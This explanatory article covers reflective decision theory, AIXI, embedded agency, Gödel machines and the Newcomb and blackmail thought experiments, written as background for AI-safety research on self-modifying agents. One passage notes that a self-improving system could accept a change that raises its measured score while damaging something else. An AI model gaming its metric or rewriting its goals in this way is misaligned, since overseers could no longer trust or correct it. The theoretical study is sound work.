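# Reflective decision theory and transparently designed AI: can a formal theory of decisions describe what an AI does?

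## Background: decision theories and an AI built from one

Reflective decision theory is the attempt to describe mathematically how an agent should choose when it can reason about and change the way it makes choices. An agent here is anything that makes observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. The subject developed in the 2000s among researchers who hoped to build an artificial intelligence (AI) from such a theory, so that people would understand its decisions because they had specified how it makes them.

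### Expected utility

A decision theory is a rule that picks out the best action, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Nearly every such rule builds on expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the scores of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a delivery robot must take a parcel across a river. The tunnel always gets the parcel there on time. The bridge gets it there early if it is open and late if it is closed, and the robot estimates an 80% chance that it is open. The robot's makers have given early delivery a score of 10, on-time delivery 7 and late delivery 0. The bridge's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the tunnel's is 1 × 7 = 7, so the robot takes the bridge. If the chance were 60%, the bridge's expected utility would be 6 and the robot would take the tunnel.

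In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \text{ if } a) \times U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is the agent's probability that *o* would follow if it took *a*, and *U* is its utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Double all the scores and add three, and the bridge still beats the tunnel, 19 to 17. Their meaning comes from a theorem of the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem puts no limit on what the agent likes. A robot that scored late parcels highest could follow the rule just as faithfully.

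The hardest part of the formula is working out what would happen if the agent took a given action. Rival decision theories differ mainly in how they do this, as Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

### A specification and a program

In the river example, someone has already listed the two actions, supplied the probabilities and scored the outcomes. A decision procedure has to work without that help. It is an exact method that takes a description of a situation and returns an action, and it is fully specified when its definition leaves no part of the choice to anyone's judgement. Soares and Fallenstein treat the ability to write one down as a test of whether anyone understands decision-making. The obvious candidate calculates the expected utility of every available action and selects the action with the highest. This requires an account of which actions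 are available to a machine whose program already settles what it will do, and of what "would happen" if it did something else. Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of the second.

They also say that nobody could run the ideal procedure. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a specification only defines the right answer, while a program gives the steps for computing one. For example, "the same items in ascending order" specifies sorting, and dozens of different programs satisfy it. Because chess is finite, "a move that secures the best result White can force" picks out the right moves in every position, but no computer could find them from the opening position by checking every continuation. For other specifications, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematically defined agent, no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

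Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, presents the distinction from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. "Run S" doesn't explain how to choose, because the question is what S should be.

### Designed and trained systems

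If someone wrote down S, understood why it chooses well, and built a machine to carry it out, that machine would be a transparently designed AI. Today's leading systems are made differently. Engineers lay out a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and write a training process that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve a score. The score first measures how well the network predicts text, and later how well it does on graded tasks. The engineers understand the training process, but they did not write the way of choosing that it produces, and nothing in the finished weights is labelled as a belief or a preference.

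A trained network is fully specified, as is an AI built from a decision theory. Its weights, the surrounding code and any random numbers determine every output. But its makers do not have a statement of the principle by which it chooses, or reasons to think that principle is a good one.

Interpretability researchers try to recover such an account after a network has been trained, by examining the activity inside it for patterns that explain its behaviour. Their account is a hypothesis about an existing system and may be wrong or incomplete. This kind of transparency therefore differs from that of a system whose designer started with an account and built the system to fit it.

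Soares and Fallenstein want the theoretical account first because they think confidence that a system will choose well in unforeseen situations requires understanding why its particular algorithm should do so. Their example is an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, which used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects candidate designs, to look for a circuit that oscillates. On a simulated circuit board, the search would have evolved one. On real hardware, it instead turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A system can thus do well in test conditions for reasons its makers never imagined. The example is good evidence that search finds solutions nobody intended, but weaker evidence for building from theory, since a designed machine also runs on physical hardware and its specification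 may have left out parts of its surroundings.

### Where the idea came from

The main advocate of building an AI this way was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His 2001 design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, covered the architecture of a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. In *My Kind of Reflection* (2008), he traced his whole philosophy of reasoning to one engineering problem, how to build an AI that applies its own principles of reasoning to itself while it rewrites its source code. He did not claim to have solved it, writing that "my reflective theory is something I'm trying to work out".

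The institute's 2007 plan, quoted in the forum thread *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, included both experiments with existing software that modifies its own code and mathematics for the rigorous analysis of self-improving AI. According to one participant, the experiments lapsed after Ben Goertzel, then the director of research, left the institute, and the people who then ran it thought practical experimentation too unsafe. This account is secondhand, but it fits the institute's later reliance on theory.

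The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) lists reflective decision theory because existing statistical decision theory offered little help with software that regularly decides to make radical changes to its own source code. Another entry covers the conditions under which an AI's goals stay the same as it modifies itself. According to that entry, giving the AI the goal of keeping its goals does not guarantee that it will keep them.

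In an interview that Baez (2011) published in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, Yudkowsky wanted anyone with a design for a self-improving AI to explain how its goals would remain stable through a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk of corrupting the goals, the chance of their surviving all billion would be only about 37%. At a one-in-a-million risk, it would be practically zero. Ordinary testing could hardly establish error rates that low, so the institute looked to mathematics.

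### Two senses of the term

People have used the term "reflective decision theory" for two different things. In the LessWrong wiki's entry, *Reflective Decision Theory*, it means a theory that an agent can follow without later wishing it had chosen by another rule. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor rewards people who are disposed to turn down money they could take.

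In a comment written around the end of 2010 in the thread *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, Yudkowsky put finding a reflective decision theory first on his theoretical to-do list. (A reply there treats *My Kind of Reflection* as the commenter's own post, and LessWrong's *Reflective Reasoning* page lists that post under Yudkowsky's name.) He used the term in a different sense, for a theory that also covers changes to whatever part of the agent makes the changes. Suppose an AI has a component that evaluates proposed changes to its code. The component can simply judge changes to the AI's vision or memory. But if the proposal is to replace the component itself, it has to judge whether the new evaluator will judge well, including when the new evaluator considers its own replacements, and so on. A biographical note on Edge similarly describes the aim as a foundation for agents that keep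 stable preferences while rewriting their source code.

The two senses differ in practice, since an agent that cannot change its code can still regret its choices. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory, which he had set out by 2010, offers a proposed solution. That makes sense if the problem is regret. But in 2011 he was still announcing that he would work on the decision theory of self-modifying systems, so he clearly did not think he had finished with the problem of self-modification.

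Freedom from regret also does not show that a theory is good. A badly built agent might approve of itself because the same mistake affects both its choices and its review of them. Yudkowsky compared this to maps of a city, where five accurate maps will agree with one another, but so will a fantasy map and four copies of it. He held that an agent that rewrites its code to better achieve its goals will become consistent as a side effect, and that nobody should pursue consistency for its own sake.

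### From a precise ideal to a practical machine

In January 2010, Yudkowsky answered readers' questions on video. One reader asked whether he was after an actual blueprint or a theory like AIXI, which is instructive but useless in practice. He replied that he wanted a blueprint, but that getting there would probably require theories too demanding to run, because they help you understand what you are trying to do. He thought one should start with a precise, impractical AI and move to a precise, practical one, rather than start with something imprecise and hope to add precision later. Experiments with imprecise systems produce observations, he argued, but the world already had plenty of such observations, and people who lack the theory cannot tell what they mean. He acknowledged that in the history of science, experiment had sometimes come before mathematics and sometimes after.

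Yudkowsky expected that little work would remain between completing the decision theory and running it as an AI. *John Baez interviews Eliezer*, a LessWrong thread of 2011, reproduces his remark from October 2009 that anyone with the complete decision process could run it as an AI, and that he would already be coding it if he had it. The thread also quotes his plan from the interview to "finish the decision theory and implement it and run the AI". Readers in the thread noticed that someone would still have to work out which utility function to use and find an efficient way to approximate the calculation.

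Others doubted that theory should come first. A commenter on *Friendly AI Research and Taskification* argued that existing decision theory was already good enough to automate 99% of jobs if anyone knew how to implement it, so a project that aimed only to build machine intelligence would concentrate on implementation. *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program* includes an analogy with aircraft: to design a safe aeroplane, you need to know something about making one that flies, and problems such as spin are hard to foresee from first principles. This seems right, but it is more an argument against theory without experiment than against theory itself. MIRI kept to its theoretical programme for some years before changing course. Its research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists decision theory and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning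 about successors smarter than oneself) as separate problems under highly reliable agent designs.

### The case in four premises

The hope behind all this was that people could know how an AI decides because they had written down how it decides. Laid out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. A fully specified decision procedure exists that picks out the best action in any situation.
2. The specification can cover the agent itself, including its reasoning about its own procedure and its changes to it.
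3. The specification describes what the built agent actually does.
4. A version that real computers can run keeps the properties that made the ideal worth having.

The objection that decisions are too hard to formalise applies to premises 1 and 2, and the objection that the computation is too large applies to premise 4.

Someone could grant premise 1 and still deny premise 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from his inputs to his rewards and look for the best input. Emmy acts in the real world and has no such function, because her environment contains her and her choice is one more fact about it. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to call that action better than the others. A specification that works for Alexei may be useless for Emmy, and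 any AI that people build will be in Emmy's position.

In the Baez interview, Yudkowsky gives a short argument for premise 3. He says that "the AI is the code", so it will not look over its code and decide whether to obey it, as people imagine. For example, he says a machine with nothing about boredom in its utility function will never tire of doing one thing forever, though humans expect a clever machine to because they want variety themselves. The argument rules out a separate mind inside the machine with opinions of its own. It does not show that the code matches the theory its programmers had in mind, because programming errors are part of the code too.

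Whether premise 4 holds depends on which property one wants to keep. Suppose the true chance that the bridge is open is 72%, but the robot, short of computing time, estimates 68%. It takes the tunnel, which has a utility of 7, although the bridge has an expected utility of 7.2. The robot chooses wrongly but loses only 0.2 in expected utility. A small error could do more damage to a guarantee that no self-modification will ever alter the agent's goals, because a proof with one faulty step may guarantee nothing.

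## What a fully specified decision procedure is: AIXI and the Gödel machine

A fully specified decision procedure may be called possible because someone can define it, because a program could compute its choices, or because a real computer could do so in useful time. Sorting is possible in all three senses, while perfect chess is computable in principle but not in practice. Whether a given program will eventually stop is a precisely defined question, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

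In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define. He offered AIXI as a definition of the general problem.

### AIXI's formula

AIXI lives for *m* cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation *o* (such as a camera image) and a reward *r* (a number). In cycle *k* it chooses

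$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big) \, W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

where the subscript 1:*m* means all the cycles from 1 to *m*, and

$$W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*W* measures how plausible a whole history of percepts is, given the actions. Each *q* is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so it serves as a hypothesis about how the world responds. *U* is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing it is like choosing a programming language. The condition under the sum in *W* keeps only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen and then produce the future under consideration.

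Each surviving program gets a weight of 2 to the minus ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Hutter credits Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for simple ones. Random worlds need no separate treatment, because a random world is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

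In the main formula, the large brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the agent's best action. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each cycle's percept before it chooses the next action. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it uses the opponent's reply that is worst for the program, where AIXI takes an average.

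### A worked example

Suppose an agent faces two levers and runs for three cycles. To keep the sums short, suppose also that only three programs exist, all unrealistically small.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 5 | 12 |

Program A has 4/7 of the total weight, so the agent begins with the left lever. The formula gives an expected total reward of about 41 for starting on the left and 31 for starting on the right. The agent pulls the left lever and the reward is 5. This rules out A, and since B has twice the weight of C, the agent now gives B a probability of 2/3 and C 1/3.

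Two pulls remain, and AIXI pulls the right lever because that gives the higher expected total over both. The right lever gives 12 with probability 1/3. If AIXI gets 12, C must be correct, so it pulls right again and ends up with 24. If it gets nothing, B must be correct, so it goes back to the left lever and ends up with 5. The expected total is 1/3 × 24 + 2/3 × 5, or about 11.3, compared with 10 for two pulls on the left. An agent that maximized only the next reward would pull left again, for a certain 5, because the expected reward from one pull on the right is 4.

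Trying the right lever is worthwhile only because the agent can choose its second pull after seeing the result of the first, which the formula captures by alternating maxima and sums. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, right-then-right would be worth 8, right-then-left 9 and left-then-left 10, so it would pull the left lever twice. The formula produces this exploration without an added term for curiosity.

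### Dependence on the reference machine

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that once someone has fixed the possible actions and percepts, a reasonable *U* and the lifetime *m*, the formula determines AIXI's actions "completely and uniquely". This is nearly true, but two actions can tie for the highest score, so the definition also needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking whichever comes first in dictionary order. With such a rule, choosing an action requires no judgement. So we can define a decision procedure for an agent in an unknown world, although no program can compute AIXI's choices in every case. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, is far too slow to use.

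Someone still has to choose *U*, although in 2003 Hutter described the theory as having no adjustable parameters. The choice hardly matters for prediction, which was a good reason to think it hardly mattered for AIXI either. When the same weighting of programs is used to predict a computable sequence of symbols, switching to another reference machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

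In the lever example, suppose that on a different machine, program C is 6 bits long. After the left lever pays 5, B is eight times as probable as C. Trying the right lever is then worth 1/9 × 24 + 8/9 × 5, or about 7.1, while pulling left twice more is worth 10, so the agent pulls left. If C was correct, the agent has missed the better lever and has seen nothing to suggest a mistake. With six or more pulls remaining it would have tried the right lever, but one can always make C long enough to prevent this.

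Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how bad this can get. In what they call a dogmatic prior, the reference machine gives a very high weight to one world. That world behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent puts about 99% of its belief in this world. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, even if all the other worlds would give it full reward, so the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. Experience can't lower its belief in this world, because while it follows the policy, this world predicts the same percepts as all the others put together.

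The policy can be almost anything that a program can carry out. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI would keep to this policy and earn 1/3 on average, though tossing a coin would earn 1/2. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy there is a reference machine on which AIXI follows it. Leike and Hutter also constructed a machine that flips the agent's actions at random before any program sees them. All policies tie on this machine, so the tie-breaking rule determines what AIXI does.

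Hutter had proved that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is optimal in this sense, because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, but only when the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. With some reference machines, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

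These machines are contrived, and the results do not show that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary one. But "ordinary" is hard to define. Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program would not be enough, because the dogmatic machine above needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines mathematically, but did not succeed.

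The first premise of the case for transparent design was that a fully specified procedure exists and picks out the best action in any situation. AIXI shows that fully specified procedures exist, one for each reference machine, but not that any of them picks out the best action in a sense everyone should accept. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, though one that may still serve as a gold standard. It still has that role. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter and Legg among its authors, treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

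### A definition without a world model

The underlying trouble is that AIXI may explore too little to correct its initial beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good method of exploration helps. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent called AIQI that has exploration built in. Unlike AIXI, AIQI has no hypotheses about how the world works and predicts only how much reward it will collect.

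For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward it will receive over the next *H* steps, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest expected total, but with a small probability it acts at random. The true total is known only after *H* steps, so the predictors learn from totals spaced at least *H* steps apart. The designer has to choose *H*, the spacing, the precision of the totals, the rate of random actions and the predictor. Once these are fixed, AIQI is as fully specified as AIXI, except that some of its actions are random.

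Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes as close as one likes to the best achievable performance. For example, suppose each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, and the designer will accept a shortfall of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then it is enough for AIQI to look 917 steps ahead and act at random once in 10,000 steps. The initial weights affect how long this takes but not whether it happens. (AIXI has no such guarantee, and no deterministic agent can have one for shortfalls under 1/4 in all computable environments.)

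The proof makes the demanding assumption that the true pattern of rewards is among those AIQI's predictor considers, even though that pattern depends on AIQI's actions, which depend on the predictor. The guarantee also compares AIQI with the best that any agent could still achieve from its current position. A robot that had driven into a river during a random action could therefore satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as possible from there. Leike and Hutter had made the same criticism of an earlier exploring agent.

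### An agent outside its world

AIXI is also limited by being outside its environment, whichever reference machine is chosen. *Embedded Agency* calls AIXI "dualistic" for this reason, since it is outside its environment as Alexei is outside the video game. Every program in the formula takes the agent's actions as input, and none produces them. The formula also assumes that AIXI will choose all its later actions by the same maximisation.

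Suppose the delivery robot runs AIXI and can ford the river, but water would get into its computer and make it choose badly from then on. It can consider a program in which its commands stop having any effect after the ford, and this may be enough to deter it from crossing. But it cannot consider the possibility that the commands themselves will change, because under every program its plan for the far bank assumes that an undamaged AIXI is giving them. It would make the same mistake if an engineer were about to rewrite its code.

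The obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as more data to predict, produced by the same laws as its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but apparently no one had worked out the details. Joint AIXI weighs programs that generate the whole history, including the actions. It judges an action by what it should expect on learning that the action was taken, so it follows a form of evidential decision theory.

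Wyeth and Hutter considered joint AIXI in a very simple world, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its reward is the same digit. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds, but they proved that for some action sequences, too irregular for any program to generate, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the rule. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given and predicts only the rewards.

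This is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it may seem, because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions. In use, the agent would pick its own and may never produce one of the bad sequences. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the probabilities in the universal distribution so that they add up to 1. They can otherwise add up to less, since some programs stop producing output. With this change, the agent learns any deterministic computable world, whatever the actions. It is an open problem whether something similar holds for worlds with randomness, and whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly in practice. Other proposals for placing an agent inside its world are more developed. Wyeth and Hutter favour one that uses reflective oracles, which are imagined devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

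### The Gödel machine

AIXI has no description of its own hardware or code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that starts with a description of both. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

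The machine begins with an initial policy, which can be any method of choosing actions, including a poor one. Alongside it runs a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory;
- which events bring rewards, and what each computation or action costs;
- whatever the designers know about the environment;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of text;
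- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher;
- the utility function.

Including the machine's own software is not circular. A program can print its own text, so it can also contain a description of itself.

The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those it initially considers more probable. Such a program can also propose a piece of code, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite the machine. It then looks for a proof of a target theorem, which has the form

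$$u(\text{run switchprog at time } t_1) > u(\text{carry on as before})$$

where *u* is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. If the searcher finds a proof and there is still time before *t*₁, the machine waits until then and hands control to *switchprog*. The new code may replace the initial policy, the searcher or both, though how far a machine can prove good things about a new prover is a difficult question in its own right.

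In an example from Schmidhuber that also involves a lever, the machine's initial policy is AIXI*tl*, which needs an extremely long set-up phase before it does anything useful. Pressing the lever brings a reward every time. If the axioms include this fact, there is a short proof that the machine should break off the set-up and start pressing. The proof only has to show that pressing has higher utility than continuing the set-up, without calculating either utility exactly.

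A Gödel machine is fully specified once its designers have supplied the hardware description, the other axioms, the initial policy and the searcher. It is computable because it is an ordinary program, and with a fast initial policy it could start acting immediately. But it may take a very long time to find its first useful proof, and until then its decisions are no better than those of its initial policy.

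### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because the alternative, "carry on as before", includes continuing the search, so the machine won't make a small improvement when waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility.

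For example, suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's earnings from 10 points an hour to 12 but delete the proof searcher, which, if kept, would find a rewrite that earns 15 after another hour. With 100 hours left, switching now would earn 1,200 points, while waiting would earn 10 + 99 × 15 = 1,495. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it.

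The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal language and that the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction). For the rewrites to be good in practice, the axioms must also be true. Axioms that misdescribe one instruction on the chip may still be consistent, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004), a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai warned that the axioms might contain bugs the AI could not fix, such as a carelessly defined utility function. Yudkowsky replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell".

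Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knew how to write all the axioms. Schmidhuber's paper treats uncertainty as no fundamental problem, since one can add the standard axioms of probability theory. But Yudkowsky pointed out that many useful shortcuts work only some of the time, so the machine would have to prove that a shortcut is probably worth using. As far as he knew, nobody had a formal system for proving things about expected utility, let alone about the expected utility of changing a theorem prover. The design therefore specifies what the axioms have to do, but much of the work of writing them remains.

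The theorem also doesn't promise that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so there can be good rewrites that the machine must pass up. Schmidhuber acknowledged this and noted that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concludes more generally that no single method can reliably certify self-improvements in every case, although guarantees are possible within fixed bounds. Schmidhuber had argued that the most sweeping results of this kind matter little to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events. This is a fair reply to the claim that useful proofs are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are easy to find.

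Later designs that borrow the name have dropped the requirement of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies the code of programming agents and keeps an archive of the variants. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes, it judges them by benchmark tests and leaves the trained models inside the agents unchanged. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only when it passes a statistical test, and they limit the total risk of error across all the tests the system will ever run. If the limit is 5%, for instance, the first test might use 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below 5%. This makes self-modification practical for learning systems with noisy results, though it misses some real improvements. However, the guarantee covers only the score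 the designers chose to measure, so a change that raises that score but damages something else would pass.

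## Whether a decision theory would choose to keep itself

A Gödel machine may replace the part of itself that chooses actions, so we can ask which ways of choosing it would keep. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it when able to switch to any other. The agent makes this choice with its existing beliefs and preferences, using the procedure under review. Evidential and causal decision theory, the two theories philosophers have discussed most, both fail this test.

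### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case that separates the two theories comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into the literature with *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of her past predictions were right.

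The two theories differ in how they interpret the term *P*(*o* if *a*) in the formula for expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional probability *P*(*o* | *a*), the probability one should assign to the outcome after learning that the agent took the action. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

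Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it would cause. One way to make this exact is to draw a graph of what causes what, cut every arrow that leads into the agent's action, set the action and trace its effects. The prediction was made earlier, so the action can't change it. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

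Suppose an agent that follows CDT hears about the game the day before the predictor examines it. If it rewrites itself as a one-boxer, the rewrite will cause her to predict one-boxing. By CDT's own standard, the rewrite is worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, so CDT is not reflectively consistent.

EDT does well in this case but fails in another, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. An AI that trades on the stock market sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million, but only in two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is one and the AI will refuse. The message explains all this. An AI that follows EDT pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal and refusing a sign that there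 is. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, the AI can work out that it will lose $100.2 million on average if it is disposed to pay and $0.6 million if it is disposed to refuse. So EDT also favours rewriting the AI, in this case so that it would refuse.

### An agent about to meet its copy

A copy of a program predicts the original perfectly well, even if Newcomb's predictor may seem far-fetched. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent whose makers are about to copy it. The agent and its copy will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating, and each wants only the highest payoff for itself. The agent's payoff comes first in each pair.

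| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once the copy exists, neither player's move causes the other's. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every *p*, so both defect and get 1. The calculation relies on outcomes that cannot happen, since two identical deterministic programs in the same position make the same move.

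Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, and the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves afterwards. Before the copying, a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate will cause both players to cooperate, which raises the payoff from 1 to 2, so CDT recommends it. If the agent misses this chance, CDT recommends against the same rewrite later, because each player now treats the other's decision as independent of its own. The rewrite would then only lower a player's expected payoff from 2*p* + 1 to 2*p*. The agent's preferences have not changed, only its view of what a rewrite would cause.

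Cooperators do better than defectors even against an imperfect copy, as long as it makes the same move more than 75% of the time. If it matches 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2.

### Why the agent cannot simply repair itself

An agent that follows CDT will remove part of this flaw without its makers' help. At its first opportunity, it will rewrite itself to follow whatever plan has the best effects from that moment on. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, calls the result "son of CDT". If the rewrite happens on a Tuesday, the new agent will one-box against a predictor who examines it on Wednesday but two-box against one who examined it on Monday.

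Soares and Fallenstein use two cases of blackmail to show why the gap matters. In the first, a researcher obtains the trading AI's source code and writes a computer virus that would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day and then does its damage unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. An AI that follows CDT pays, because once the virus is out, its only choice is between losing $100 million and losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. The researcher would not blackmail an AI that was sure to refuse, so with enough warning, an AI that follows CDT would rewrite itself to refuse before the researcher obtained its code.

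In the second case, which they call retro-blackmail, the researcher has the AI's original code, from before any rewriting. The researcher uses it to predict everything the AI will do, including how it will rewrite itself. The AI knows this and has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. Its possible losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Researcher expects payment and releases the virus | Researcher expects refusal and does nothing |
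|---|---|---|
| **AI stays as it is and would pay** | 100 | 0 |
| **AI rewrites itself to refuse** | 150 | 0 |

The prediction depends on the original code, and nothing the AI does now can change what that code was. According to CDT, then, the rewrite can never help and may cost $50 million. An AI that was sure the researcher expected payment would even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher's model of the AI reproduces this reasoning, so the researcher correctly predicts payment and collects. The AI would have lost nothing if its original code had led it to accept the rewrite.

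Acting earlier does not help the AI, because its original code exists from its first moment, and only its makers can act before then. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think that people cannot leave decision theory for the machine to work out. Their argument depends on an opponent who can accurately predict an agent from its old code, and nobody knows how common such opponents would be. But the agent's own programmers would be well placed to make such predictions.

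### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, combines two ideas. The first is policy selection. A policy is a complete plan that gives an action for every possible observation. An agent that selects policies finds

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_o P(o \text{ if } \pi) \times U(o)$$

where π runs over all the policies, and then does whatever π* prescribes for what it has observed. It calculates the probabilities as they stood before the observation, which is why the theory is "updateless".

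In the first blackmail case, a policy of paying leads to a virus and a $100 million loss, while a policy of refusing leads to neither, so the agent chooses to refuse. If a virus appeared anyway, the agent would still refuse, although paying would then save it $50 million.

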